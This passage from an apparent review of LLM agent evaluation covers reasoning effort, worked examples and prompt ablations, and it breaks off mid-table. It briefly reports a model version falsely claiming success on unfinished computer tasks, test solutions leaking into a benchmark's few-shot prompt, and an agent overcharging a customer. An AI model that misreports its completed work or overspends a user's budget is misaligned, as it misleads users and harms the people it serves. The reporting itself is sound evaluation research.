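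In a simulated home, reasoning helped with some skills and hurt others. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, by having them choose how many degrees an agent should turn or how far it should move. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus got better at describing what was in view and at planning a sequence of household actions, but worse at pointing the camera at an object and at walking up to one. The planning test used ready-made navigation commands instead of fine movements, so the agent could succeed without judging angles and distances.

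Peng and colleagues propose that reasoning interferes with the intuitive execution of basic actions. Their own results give some reason to doubt that this is generally true. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had the highest success rate of 15 models on both movement tasks, pointing the camera (64%) and navigation (63%). The study compared different models, not o3 with reasoning on and off, so o3 might do better still without reasoning. But the result shows that a model can reason and still move more accurately than its competitors.

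Reasoning clearly helped in a system that divides work between an orchestrator and sub-agents. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B as the orchestrator, which broke up the task and handed the parts to sub-agents that searched the web, ran code and read files. The researchers could turn reasoning on separately for the orchestrator and for the sub-agents.

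| Where reasoning is on | GAIA | AIME (competition maths) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 12.7% | 20.0% | 42.4% |
| Sub-agents only | 15.8% | 25.0% | 41.9% |
| Orchestrator only | 23.0% | 55.0% | 58.6% |
| Both | 24.8% | 55.0% | 58.6% |

The GAIA column is the most relevant because the other two benchmarks consist of questions that a model can often answer by reasoning alone. On GAIA, reasoning in the orchestrator added about 10 points and reasoning in the sub-agents added 3. Reasoning also improved a single Qwen3-8B agent that used the tools itself, from 15.2% to 21.8%, so the gain didn't depend on having sub-agents. The orchestrator's reasoning added 0.6 seconds per question, while the sub-agents' reasoning added 6.1 seconds because they generated it for every tool call.

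Built-in reasoning can also affect how a model responds to a change in the scaffold. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, one with built-in reasoning and one without, on 309 computer tasks. In one condition, the agents could only look at screenshots, click and type. In the other, they could also call text-based tools that act directly on applications. The figures are averages over five runs.

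| Model version | Screenshots only | Screenshots and tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 30.5% | 34.5% | +4.0 |
| Without reasoning | 25.4% | 19.5% | −5.9 |

The reasoning version outscored the version without reasoning by 5 points without the tools and by 15 points with them, so the estimated benefit of reasoning depends heavily on which scaffold a tester uses. The version without reasoning used a tool on fewer tasks (10% against 18%) and more often reported success on tasks it had not completed (33% against 22%). It also produced 97 made-up tool names, though all of them came from two tasks.

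However, tool use can't explain all of the change, because scores also moved in four applications where neither version called a tool. On tasks in the image editor GIMP, the version without reasoning dropped from 57.7% to 34.6%, while the reasoning version rose from 60.8% to 67.7%. Fan and colleagues attribute such changes to the altered prompt and to chance. The tool descriptions may therefore have distracted the version without reasoning even where it didn't call any tools. Each version also had its own training, so they differ in more than reasoning, and the researchers treat the result as an association.

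### Effort levels in 2026 models

Results for newer models are more favourable to high effort, at least on difficult coding tasks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's figures, reports that the Fable 5 family scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at max on the harder part of FrontierCode, a test of realistic coding work. Each score is an average over five attempts. Most of the gain came below the max setting, as Fable 5 scored 29.3% at extra-high. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored around 5% to 6% at every level.

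The highest effort setting isn't always the best. On Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, Fable 5 did best at high effort rather than max, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, lists what appear to be overall scores for the later Claude Fable 5.1 of 43 at medium effort, 47 at high, 50 at extra-high and 49 at max. The one-point drop at max is small, and the overall scores don't show performance on agent tasks separately.

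The 2025 result therefore holds only in a weaker form for the Fable 5 generation. More effort can greatly improve an agent's score, but the gain may shrink or disappear near the top of the scale. The flat results for GPT-5.5 suggest that other developers' models may not follow the same curve. None of these figures covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which came out in the autumn of 2026, so it is still unknown whether high effort lowers their scores on any agent tasks.

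### Why more reasoning can lower a score

One possible cause is that an agent that reasons more interacts less with its environment. It may guess an answer it could have looked up. The costs that Kapoor and colleagues report allow a rough check. Reasoning tokens cost money, so a run at higher effort should cost more if the agent takes the same steps. But in 10 of the 17 comparisons in which accuracy fell, the cost fell too. On the airline tasks, for example, the cost of running Opus 4.1 fell from $180 to $140. In 12 of the 15 comparisons in which accuracy rose, the cost also rose.

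This suggests that many of the losses coincided with shorter runs, but it doesn't establish that the shorter runs caused them, because an agent that has made a fatal mistake may also stop early. Less interaction did no harm in the orchestrator experiment. With reasoning on, the orchestrator averaged 2.0 turns per question instead of 3.6 and 1.1 tool calls instead of 2.7, and its accuracy went up. Skipping a step lowers accuracy only if the step would have given the agent information it needed.

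An agent can also run out of steps or tokens. Built-in reasoning doesn't normally count as a step, unlike a call to a "think" tool, so a step limit matters only if the reasoning leads the agent to take more steps. Peng and colleagues allowed 15 steps for each movement task. In their main results, the successful runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus took between four and eight steps on average, so the limit probably doesn't explain most of the loss.

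Token limits are a more plausible explanation in the tool-selection test. Dai and colleagues describe a limit of eight turns and 30,000 tokens per response, with up to 4,096 tokens of tool documentation at each turn. Eight full turns of documentation would total 32,768 tokens, so if documentation counts towards the limit, a model that also writes long thoughts could run out of room before it submits its list. Counting the runs that ended this way, with reasoning on and off, would show how much of the fall in F1 the token limit explains.

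The remaining explanation is noise. Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their combinations only once because repeated runs were too expensive. If two separate runs on $n$ tasks have success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For Opus 4.1 on the 50 airline tasks, the standard error is 9.7 points, so the fall of 22 points is about 2.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one comparison in 45, and there were 36 comparisons, so the fall could be due to chance. By the same formula, only two other changes exceed two standard errors. Both are rises for o4-mini, of 20 points on CORE-Bench with a general-purpose scaffold and 27 points on USACO. Chance can't plausibly explain the USACO rise, which covers 307 problems and is about seven standard errors. The formula assumes that the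 two runs used different tasks, but they used the same ones, so the true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller and a few of the smaller changes may be real.

Scores fell in 17 comparisons and rose in 15, which is also about what chance would produce. The leaderboard results are therefore good evidence that higher effort doesn't reliably help agents, but weak evidence that it usually hurts them. It most likely did hurt on the airline tasks, where all three models did worse. Repeating each run several times, as Fan and colleagues did, would show whether that loss is real.

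## Experiments that add worked examples

A worked example gives an agent new information about the task, such as which commands the environment accepts and what a finished job looks like, whereas raising the model's reasoning effort only gives the agent more room to think. For an agent, the example is usually a trajectory, which can run to thousands of tokens, so testers have more to decide than in a question-answering test.

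Researchers can show the agent a whole trajectory or a snippet of one or two steps. They can use the same example for every task, or retrieve the most similar ones from a pool of solved tasks, either once at the start or at every step. They also choose how many examples to include and where to put them. Whole trajectories normally go before the task. Snippets can go at the end of the prompt, after the agent's history, because models tend to give more weight to recent text. An example of $L$ tokens placed before the task adds about $nL$ input tokens over a run of $n$ steps.

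### Trajectories and snippets on AppWorld

Gupta and colleagues tested most of these choices on AppWorld, using GPT-4o. AppWorld has training tasks and a way to check solutions, but no solved trajectories to use as examples, so the researchers had the agent produce them:

1. The agent attempts each unsolved training task. If the pool already contains solved tasks, the prompt includes the most similar one as an example.
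2. AppWorld's unit tests check that the agent made the required changes, made no others, and gave the right answer if the task asked for one.
3. Successful trajectories join the pool. The agent retries the failed tasks in the next round, when it has more examples to draw on.

This produced solutions to 141 of 147 tasks. To find examples for a test task, the researchers turned the task descriptions into vectors and picked the solved tasks with the highest cosine similarity to the test task, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. They also tried BERTScore recall, which compares descriptions word by word.

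Picking each example separately can waste space. If a task involves finding a bill in an email and then paying it, the two closest matches might both be about email. Set selection avoids this by scoring the examples together. In its simplest form, for a task description with words $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and a set of examples $Z$, the score is

$$\text{score}(Z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \max_{z \in Z}\ \max_{j}\ \text{sim}(x_i, z_j)$$

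where $z_j$ is the $j$-th word of an example's description. Each word of the task counts only through its best match anywhere in the set, so a second example adds to the score only if it matches something better than the first one did.

The table gives the results on 168 test tasks. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios with three variants each, and the fourth column counts a scenario only if the agent solved all three.

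| Examples in the prompt | Tasks solved | Tasks solved on repeated runs | Scenarios solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% | 15.2% | 21.9 |
| One, fixed and handwritten | 50.6% | 40.5% | 30.4% | 14.6 |
| One, random | 58.9% | 43.5% | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| One, by cosine similarity | 64.0% | 57.1% | 44.6% | 13.4 |
| One, by word matching | 61.0% | 52.4% | 44.6% | 13.5 |
| Two, random | 58.9% | 45.8% | 33.9% | 13.8 |
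| Two, by cosine similarity | 63.7% | 57.1% | 44.6% | 12.6 |
| Two, by word matching | 64.9% | 59.5% | 50.0% | 12.2 |
| Two, selected as a set | 65.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% | 11.5 |

Using the single most similar trajectory as an example raised the score by 29 points compared with using no examples. The paper's introduction reports a 16-point advantage over the fixed handwritten example, but the figures in the table give 13.4 points.

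The 29-point gain came in three steps. The handwritten example added 15.5 points, replacing it with a random trajectory from the agent's own pool added 8.3, and choosing the most similar trajectory instead added 5.1. So more than four fifths of the gain came without matching examples to tasks. The second step is hard to interpret because it compares one handwritten example with many different agent-written ones, and the handwritten one may just have been a poor choice.

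Similarity mattered more for reliability. Using the most similar example instead of a random one raised the share of tasks solved on repeated runs by almost 14 percentage points. Part of that gain could be an artefact, because if the random example changed between runs, that alone would make the results less consistent.

The evidence for set selection is weak. With two examples, set selection beat ordinary word matching by about one and a half tasks (0.9 points) and by two scenarios out of 56.

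Each extra trajectory added about 100,000 tokens per task. At 12 or 13 steps per task, that suggests each trajectory was around 8,000 tokens long and the agent reread it at every step. Going from one trajectory to two raised the average cost by 40%. A good example offsets some of this increase by shortening the run. The agent needed 21.9 steps without examples and 13.4 with the most similar one.

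Snippets are much shorter than full trajectories. Each one consists of a step from a solved trajectory and the step after it. After each thought, the system searches the solved trajectories for similar thoughts and adds snippets for up to two matches to the end of the prompt. The model uses them for its next thought and action, and the system then replaces them. Gupta and colleagues found that snippets generally helped while adding very few tokens. But adding them to the best pair of trajectories left the score at 65.8%, and on a harder set of 417 tasks the score fell from 38.7% to 38.2%. Snippets therefore look like a substitute for a second trajectory when tokens are scarce, and there is little reason to add them to a prompt that already has two good trajectories.

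On the harder test set, which includes apps that appear in none of the examples, two trajectories selected together beat the fixed example by 5 points, compared with 15 on the ordinary test set. The benefit of choosing examples carefully may depend on having close matches in the pool. The experiments in the next section test this more directly.

### Agents that reuse their own successes

Gupta and colleagues also gave GPT-4o's trajectories to the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Its success rate was 14 percentage points higher with two selected trajectories plus snippets than with the fixed example. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini with examples it had produced itself.

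Their agent starts with a database of a few human-written trajectories and works through a series of training tasks. It writes a plan, and before each thought and each action it retrieves the most relevant stretches of earlier trajectories. When it completes a task, the new trajectory is added to the database. The researchers discard failed runs because they mix good and bad steps that are hard to tell apart.

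The experiments used ALFWorld and two other benchmarks: InterCode-SQL, in which the agent queries a database to answer questions, and Wordcraft, in which it combines elements to make new ones. Each figure is an average over five repetitions.

| Database of examples | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Plus all of the agent's successes | 89% | 79% | 64% |
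| With selection of whole databases | 91% | 78% | 64% |
| With selection of single trajectories | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| With both kinds of selection | 93% | 82% | 69% |

The two kinds of selection deal with the fact that repeating the same procedure gave databases of quite different quality. An early trajectory can steer the agent towards a certain way of solving tasks, and its later successes then repeat that approach. To select whole databases, the researchers grew five in parallel and periodically replaced the worst with a copy of the best. To select single trajectories, they scored each trajectory $\tau$ by how often the agent succeeded when it used it:

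$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i f_i(\tau)}{\sum_i f_i(\tau)}$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 if the agent solved task $i$ and 0 if it failed, and $f_i(\tau)$ is the number of times it retrieved $\tau$ during that task. A trajectory that the agent retrieves mostly on easy tasks gets a high score even if it doesn't help. The researchers limit this problem by comparing only trajectories that solve the same training task and keeping the one with the highest score.

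They also compared the effects of better examples and a better model on ALFWorld. With the human-written examples, switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o raised the success rate from 73% to 88%. GPT-4o-mini reached 84% with its own examples after 100 training tasks and 89% after 3,500. After 3,500 tasks, using its own examples had therefore raised the success rate about as much as switching models, by 16 points compared with 15. The paper's text reports a 20-point gain for the basic method, but that figure fits only the version with both kinds of selection.

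A tester who gave GPT-4o-mini its own database and GPT-4o the human-written one would conclude that the two models were about equally good at ALFWorld. The comparison did not include GPT-4o with a self-generated database, so it can't show whether the stronger model would again have scored higher, although at 88% it had little room to improve.

Every agent in the comparison had examples. The baseline for ALFWorld drew on 18 human-written trajectories, up to six at a time. The self-generated database was larger, more likely to contain a close match to the current task, and written in the model's own style. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these three advantages. Most of the gain from enlarging the database came in the first quarter of the training tasks, and some added trajectories made the agent worse.

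Letting the agent try again is an alternative to giving it better examples. With the human-written examples, GPT-4o-mini solved 87% of ALFWorld tasks in at least one of two attempts and 92% in at least one of three. But extra attempts help a user only if there is a way to tell which one worked, whereas the database helps on the first try.

### Choosing new examples at every step

An example that helps an agent search for an object may be useless once the agent has found it. In *DICE*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether choosing new examples at each step is better than choosing them once per task. All their runs used GPT-3.5-turbo.

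They start from the idea that a demonstration $d$ contains some transferable knowledge, $TK$, along with details that matter only to the original task and could mislead the agent. The ideal demonstration would minimise

$$J = I(d; TK) - \beta\, I(TK; A_t)$$

where $A_t$ is the agent's next action, $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalises excess detail and the second rewards knowledge that helps predict the right action.

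Neither term can be computed directly. Wang and colleagues treat the first as constant, and since the next action isn't known yet, they use the agent's history in its place. A small model, Gemma 2 2B, writes down the useful knowledge in each demonstration and in the history so far. The method then picks

$$d^\star = \arg\max_d\ \log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(TK_d, TK_t))}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\text{sim}(TK_{d'}, TK_t))}$$

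The denominator is the same for every candidate, so this selects the demonstration whose summary is most similar to the summary of the current situation. In practice, the method is close to ordinary retrieval by similarity, applied to summaries and repeated at each step. The researchers also prove that the ideal form of their criterion tightens an upper bound on a model's error on new cases. The proof doesn't cover the approximation they ran, and a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a higher score.

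The table compares the method with a standard ReAct agent and with two older ways of choosing examples: KATE, which retrieves the nearest neighbours, and EPR, which trains a separate retriever.

| Selection of examples | HotpotQA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct examples | 32.1% | 57.5% | 28.0% |
| KATE, once per task | 34.7% | 58.2% | 30.5% |
| EPR, once per task | 36.5% | 60.3% | 30.1% |
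| DICE, once per task | 36.3% | 61.2% | 31.3% |
| DICE, at every step | 41.4% | 67.9% | 35.0% |

DICE did about as well as EPR when used to choose examples once per task. Choosing them at every step added 4 to 7 points. On ALFWorld, the full gain over standard ReAct was 14 of 134 tasks, less than two standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. The gain on HotpotQA was about three standard errors, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be luck.

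This seems to conflict with the AppWorld result, where adding snippets retrieved at every step to the best pair of trajectories did not improve results. But the AppWorld agent kept two well-matched trajectories in view throughout, and it ran on a stronger model. Examples may also help less when the scaffold is more elaborate. On WebShop, DICE added 7.0 points to ReAct, 3.2 to Reflexion, in which the agent criticises its failures and tries again, and 1.5 to LATS, which searches through many possible action sequences. But on HotpotQA, it added between 7 and 9 points to each of the three.

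### Hundreds of demonstrations

*LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models play simple games better when given many more examples. The prompt held up to 512 complete expert episodes, filling as much as a million tokens. It didn't explain the rules, so the demonstrations were the main source of information about the task. The models included GPT-4o, several versions of Gemini, and three early models with built-in reasoning (o1-mini, o1-preview and o1).

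| Task | Effect of adding demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Atari game (Phoenix) | One helped most models slightly; more brought no further gain |
| Chess against a very weak opponent | Little effect; models lost most games |
| Easy crosswords | Little effect for most; o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash got worse |
| Tic-tac-toe | o1-mini and o1-preview improved, reaching expert level with 256 |
| Walking to a target on a grid | Gemini models improved when given coordinates; most models got worse when given a map drawn in text characters |
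| Controlling a simulated cheetah | One helped every model except o1-mini; more than two hurt |

Ruoss and colleagues call the losses "in-context interference". On the cheetah and grid tasks, the models' actions remained legal but became less effective, so formatting errors don't explain the decline. Better formatting also doesn't explain why the first cheetah demonstration helped, since nearly all the models produced valid commands without one.

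The researchers also checked whether the models could use such long prompts. They showed a model one episode and then had it play the same episode, so it only had to copy the actions. Every model except o1-mini did well. Most models could therefore find and repeat the right action in a demonstration, but often couldn't work out what to do in a new position.

These demonstrations differed from the AppWorld ones in ways that may matter more than their number. They contained only states and actions, with no thoughts, and the researchers sampled them at random instead of retrieving similar ones. It is also very hard to infer the reasons for a chess engine's moves from the moves alone. For each model and task, the researchers used a single demonstration when deciding whether to ask for reasoning and whether to list the legal moves, which could favour one demonstration over none or many. The experiment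 is good evidence that adding more expert actions often doesn't help, but it doesn't contradict the finding that a well-chosen trajectory with reasoning does.

For longer games, even one demonstration can be impractical. In *BALROG*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tested models on six games without any demonstrations. They supplied human demonstrations and the code to use them, but judged the experiment too expensive to run. One demonstration of NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, can take 700,000 tokens. An agent that reread it at each of 1,000 steps would process 700 million tokens in one game, although caching would reduce the price. BALROG's published scores therefore don't show whether examples help in very long tasks. The paper does give a reason to think they might help, since models correctly identified rotten food in NetHack as dangerous when asked, yet their agents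 often died from eating it.

### Examples for models that already reason

The large gains on AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop all come from models without built-in reasoning. For reasoning models, the clearest evidence that worked examples can lower accuracy comes from question answering. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes tests of five open reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters, with and without worked solutions to related problems in the prompt. On the 2025 AIME maths competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by as much as 35%. The losses were smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, at 1% to 5% with one example and 4% to 8% with three. Two of the models had trained on reasoning of the same style as the examples, so an unfamiliar style doesn't seem to be the cause.

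The same loss may not occur in agent tests, because a worked example for an agent also shows how to use the tools and what the environment returns, which a maths solution doesn't. Demonstrations had mixed effects on early reasoning models in the games Ruoss and colleagues tested. They brought o1-mini to expert level at tic-tac-toe but made it worse at crosswords.

For newer models, *DETOUR* (2026) measures how much the choice of example matters. The agent has to identify something that a person only half remembers, such as a film. It can search the web and question a second model, which holds an image or recording that stands in for the person's memory. The researchers tested 56 worked examples on the same 100 tasks, with one example in the prompt at a time.

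| Model | Worst example | Best example | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.5% | 59.6% | 14.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.6% | 54.8% | 18.2 points |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 27.0% | 68.4% | 41.4 points |

Some of this spread is noise. When the researchers repeated the full text-only test with the standard example, the 95% interval around Gemini's average was ±7.5 points, so the example may not account for much of Gemini's range. The intervals for GPT-5 and Kimi were ±1.5 and ±2.3 points, which makes a real effect more likely for them. The extreme scores still need some caution because they aren't whole percentages, as scores on 100 tasks should be, so some tasks seem to be missing from the averages.

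Examples that mentioned the memory model more often tended to produce higher scores. The correlation was weak in all three models (0.21 to 0.29) and statistically significant only for GPT-5. An example might help by reminding the agent to use a tool it would otherwise neglect, but counting how often the word "memory" appears is a crude way to test that.

*DETOUR* shows that a reasoning model's score can depend on which example it sees. It doesn't show that the model needs an example, because every condition includes one. Running a current reasoning model on an agent benchmark with no example, a random example and a well-matched example would test this.

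### Test tasks among the examples

The official code for TAU-bench includes a "few-shot" agent, which reads its examples from a file. Kapoor and colleagues used it for the airline tasks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and spent about $1,000 running it with different models. They then discovered that the file contained tasks from the test itself, so the prompt had included solutions to some of the test problems.

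The researchers found the leak with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to read agent logs and flag behaviour that matches a written description. The leak was not visible from the scores alone. The researchers were looking for several kinds of problem, including wrong tool calls, failure to follow instructions, and cheating. Their description of cheating included having access to leaked answers, and one of their examples is an agent that passed a task by using leaked data in its few-shot prompt.

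The leaderboard no longer includes any results from the few-shot agent. Its remaining TAU-bench scores, including those that show a drop for Claude Opus 4.1 at high effort, come from a general-purpose scaffold.

Kapoor and colleagues give no estimate of how much the leak raised scores. A rough limit on the effect of direct copying is easy to work out. Suppose the examples include $m$ of the $n$ test tasks, and the agent would normally solve a share $p$ of those. If it now solves all of them, its score rises by

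$$\frac{m}{n}(1-p)$$

With 50 tasks, five leaked examples and $p = 0.5$, the increase is 5 points, about the same as the gain from choosing the most similar trajectory on AppWorld. A model that is better at noticing and copying the leaked solution would also gain more than other models, which could change the ranking. The agents still made mistakes despite the leak. In one run, Opus 4.1 at high effort charged a customer $2,010 when the budget was $1,000, and used the wrong payment method.

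### Checks before using demonstrations

The file came from the benchmark's own repository, so testers can't assume that official examples are safe. They should compare every example with every test task before the first paid run. Comparing task numbers isn't enough, because a benchmark may contain near-copies of a task under different numbers. On AppWorld, an example from one variant of a scenario would largely reveal the solutions to the other two, so all variants of a scenario have to stay on the same side of the split. If an agent collects its own examples, its database must stop growing before the test begins, or later test tasks will benefit from earlier ones.

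Testers should also choose their examples using tasks that are not in the test. If they try 56 examples on the same 100 tasks and report the best score, that score will reflect luck as well as any real improvement. Scoring the chosen example on new tasks avoids this, and reporting results for several examples shows how much the score depends on the choice.

The source of the examples also matters when testers compare models. A fixed set gives every model the same examples, but it may favor the model that wrote them. Letting each model build its own database is also fair in one sense, but the results then depend on how well the model collects examples as well as how well it acts. With either method, testers need to run each model without examples too. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the examples helped, had no effect, or caused the kind of interference seen in the cheetah task.

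## Experiments that take the prompt apart

A worked example brings several things into the prompt at once: the form of a valid action, a way of searching, a plan and, in a ReAct prompt, a set of thoughts. To find out which of them raises the score, researchers keep the form of the prompt, corrupt one ingredient, and check whether the gain survives. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) measures the damage done by wrong labels with a ratio that works for any ingredient:

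$$L = \frac{y_{\text{intact}} - y_{\text{corrupted}}}{y_{\text{intact}} - y_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $y_{\text{none}}$ is the score without the material under test. If $L$ is 0, the corruption did not lower the score, and if $L$ is 1, it removed the whole gain. The ratio makes sense only if the intact prompt raised the score.

### Demonstrations with random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models solved examples of classification and multiple-choice questions, then replaced the correct answers with random ones. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example questions with unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most setups, and examples that no longer paired a question with an answer gave about the same scores as no examples. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mostly show what the questions and answers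 look like, and that the model can already get from one to the other.

Later work found that results varied widely around these averages. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* reported that GPT-J, a small open model, was 80 points less accurate on one hate-speech dataset when the examples had entirely wrong labels than when they had correct ones. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) found that random labels hurt performance on almost every dataset when the examples resembled the test question. Agents that retrieve similar trajectories also use examples that resemble the current task.

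Larger models also follow the labels more closely. When Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed every label in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model was following the reversed labels. The accuracy of small models barely changed. Newer results for small models conflict. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with little more than a billion parameters could learn reversed labels, but in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched them only about half the time on sentiment tasks, no better than guessing.

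The finding about format has held up better. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), shuffling the labels of audio examples didn't affect how often models used the right output format, though it made their transcriptions noticeably worse. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) examined the internals of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found that one part of the answer follows the demonstrations and another follows the meaning of the words. Models evidently use both, in proportions that depend on the model and the task.

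### Corrupted thoughts on ALFWorld

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati applied the same approach to agents. They rewrote the two examples in the original ReAct prompts and left the test tasks and the simulator alone. Six of their variations change the thoughts:

- Gathered thoughts: one long thought before the first action replaces the thoughts scattered through the example. Since the agent can't yet know where anything is, "now I find a spraybottle" becomes "once I find a spraybottle".
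- Anonymised thoughts: the same long thought, but with phrases such as "the object" and "the desired location" instead of names.
- Placebo thoughts: every thought is a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step.
- Reversed order: the sentences within each thought change places.
- Inserted failures: the example contains two impossible actions, such as putting down an apple that the agent isn't holding, each followed by the reply "Nothing happens".
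- Explained failures: the same, with a thought after each failure that gives the reason for it.

*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, added an actions-only prompt and a second version of GPT-4. The table gives their success rates.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
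|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 34.3% | 44.0% | – | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| Standard ReAct | 27.6% | 50.7% | 23.3% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| Gathered thoughts | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Anonymised thoughts | 41.0% | 50.7% | 33.3% | 26.6% | 46.6% |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Reversed order | 28.3% | 42.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Inserted failures | 43.3% | 47.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
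| Explained failures | 41.6% | 44.7% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 30.0% |

The two versions of the paper differ slightly. The 2024 version reports a score of 44.7% for GPT-3.5-Instruct with standard ReAct, and it attributes the scores in the March column to the June model.

Verma and colleagues concluded that the content of the thoughts has minimal influence on performance. The placebo results for GPT-3.5-Turbo (27.6% to 30%) and GPT-4 (23.3% to 36.6%) fit that conclusion. But task-specific thoughts clearly seemed to matter for Claude 3 Opus, which had the highest score of any model with standard ReAct. Its score dropped from 56.6% to 30% with the placebo, and it dropped just as far when the only thoughts in the examples were explanations of failures. Verma and colleagues mention Claude's decline in both versions of the paper but still treat the results as refuting the idea that task-specific thoughts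 matter.

The GPT-4 result is weaker than it looks because the sample is small. To save money, the researchers tested GPT-4 and Claude on only 60 tasks, compared with 134 for the GPT-3.5 models. Claude fell from 34 tasks solved to 18, or about three standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. GPT-4 rose from 14 to 22, about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

The actual samples may be even smaller. All 41 ALFWorld scores for GPT-4 and Claude are multiples of 1/30. With 60 tasks, about half the scores should correspond to an odd number of solved tasks, but none does, so the scores probably come from 30 tasks. In that case, Claude's drop is about 2.2 standard errors and GPT-4's rise is about 1.1. The confidence intervals in the 2025 paper don't help determine whether the sample was 30 or 60, because their widths fit a sample of 100.

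### Was there a gain to explain?

The actions-only row changes how the rest of the table reads. GPT-3.5-Turbo and the June version of GPT-4 did better without any thoughts, and GPT-4 did so by 43 points. For these two models, standard ReAct produced no gain that a placebo could preserve or destroy. Thoughts raised the scores of only GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude, by 7 and 13 points, and neither difference is much more than one standard error. Claude's $L$ for the placebo is

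$$\frac{56.6 - 30.0}{56.6 - 43.3} = 2.0$$

so the placebo cost it twice as much as the real thoughts had added. With a denominator this uncertain, the figure is only a rough guide.

The placebo also tests the idea that thoughts help because writing them gives the model more computation. The agents copied the pattern of their examples, so with placebo examples they wrote extra text that contained no plan. Four of the models were also run with actions only, and all four scored lower with the placebo. Only GPT-4's gap, 33 points, is clearly too large to be chance, and repeating a stock phrase may be a poor way to use extra computation. Still, these results show no sign that extra text helps regardless of its content.

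Placing the thoughts at the start worked better than scattering them for every GPT model, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain of 19 points is more than three standard errors. In an example from Bhambri and colleagues, an agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. With scattered thoughts, it picked up the pencil, rejected the first shelf because it was empty and the second because it held a mug, and eventually failed. With a single plan at the start, it completed the task. These results are good evidence against the claim that thoughts have to alternate with actions, at least on ALFWorld, where nothing moves unless the agent moves it. In a changing environment, a plan made at the start could go out of date.

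Two of the other variations support the paper's conclusion less than it suggests. Reversing the sentences made little difference, which the paper argues is what should happen if a model ignores its thoughts. But the same should happen if the model uses them, because both orders contain the same information.

The paper describes the variation with inserted failures as weaker guidance and reports that it improved the GPT models. But the printed prompt contains no thoughts, so the right comparison is with the actions-only prompt. Compared with that prompt, adding failures raised three models' scores by 3 to 10 points and lowered GPT-4's by 10, and none of these changes is much more than 1.5 standard errors. GPT-4's reported rise from 26.7% to 60% probably came from removing the thoughts rather than from showing it mistakes.

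Bhambri and colleagues also ran the thought variations on WebShop, but the scores are too low to distinguish the prompts. No model exceeded 9%, compared with the 40% that Yao and colleagues reported. GPT-4 and Claude attempted only 50 tasks each, so the difference between 4% and 8% is two purchases. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that scores were low because their randomly sampled requests had little in common with the example in the prompt, but Yao and colleagues also used a single example for 500 different requests.

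### Mismatched demonstrations

The remaining variations change the examples themselves. The synonym prompt renames objects and places, so a cabinet becomes a cupboard. Another changes the destination and adds pointless repeated actions, and a third shows only the shortest solution. The last three use examples from other ALFWorld task types.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
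|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the same type (standard) | 27.6% | 50.7% | 23.3% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| Synonyms | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
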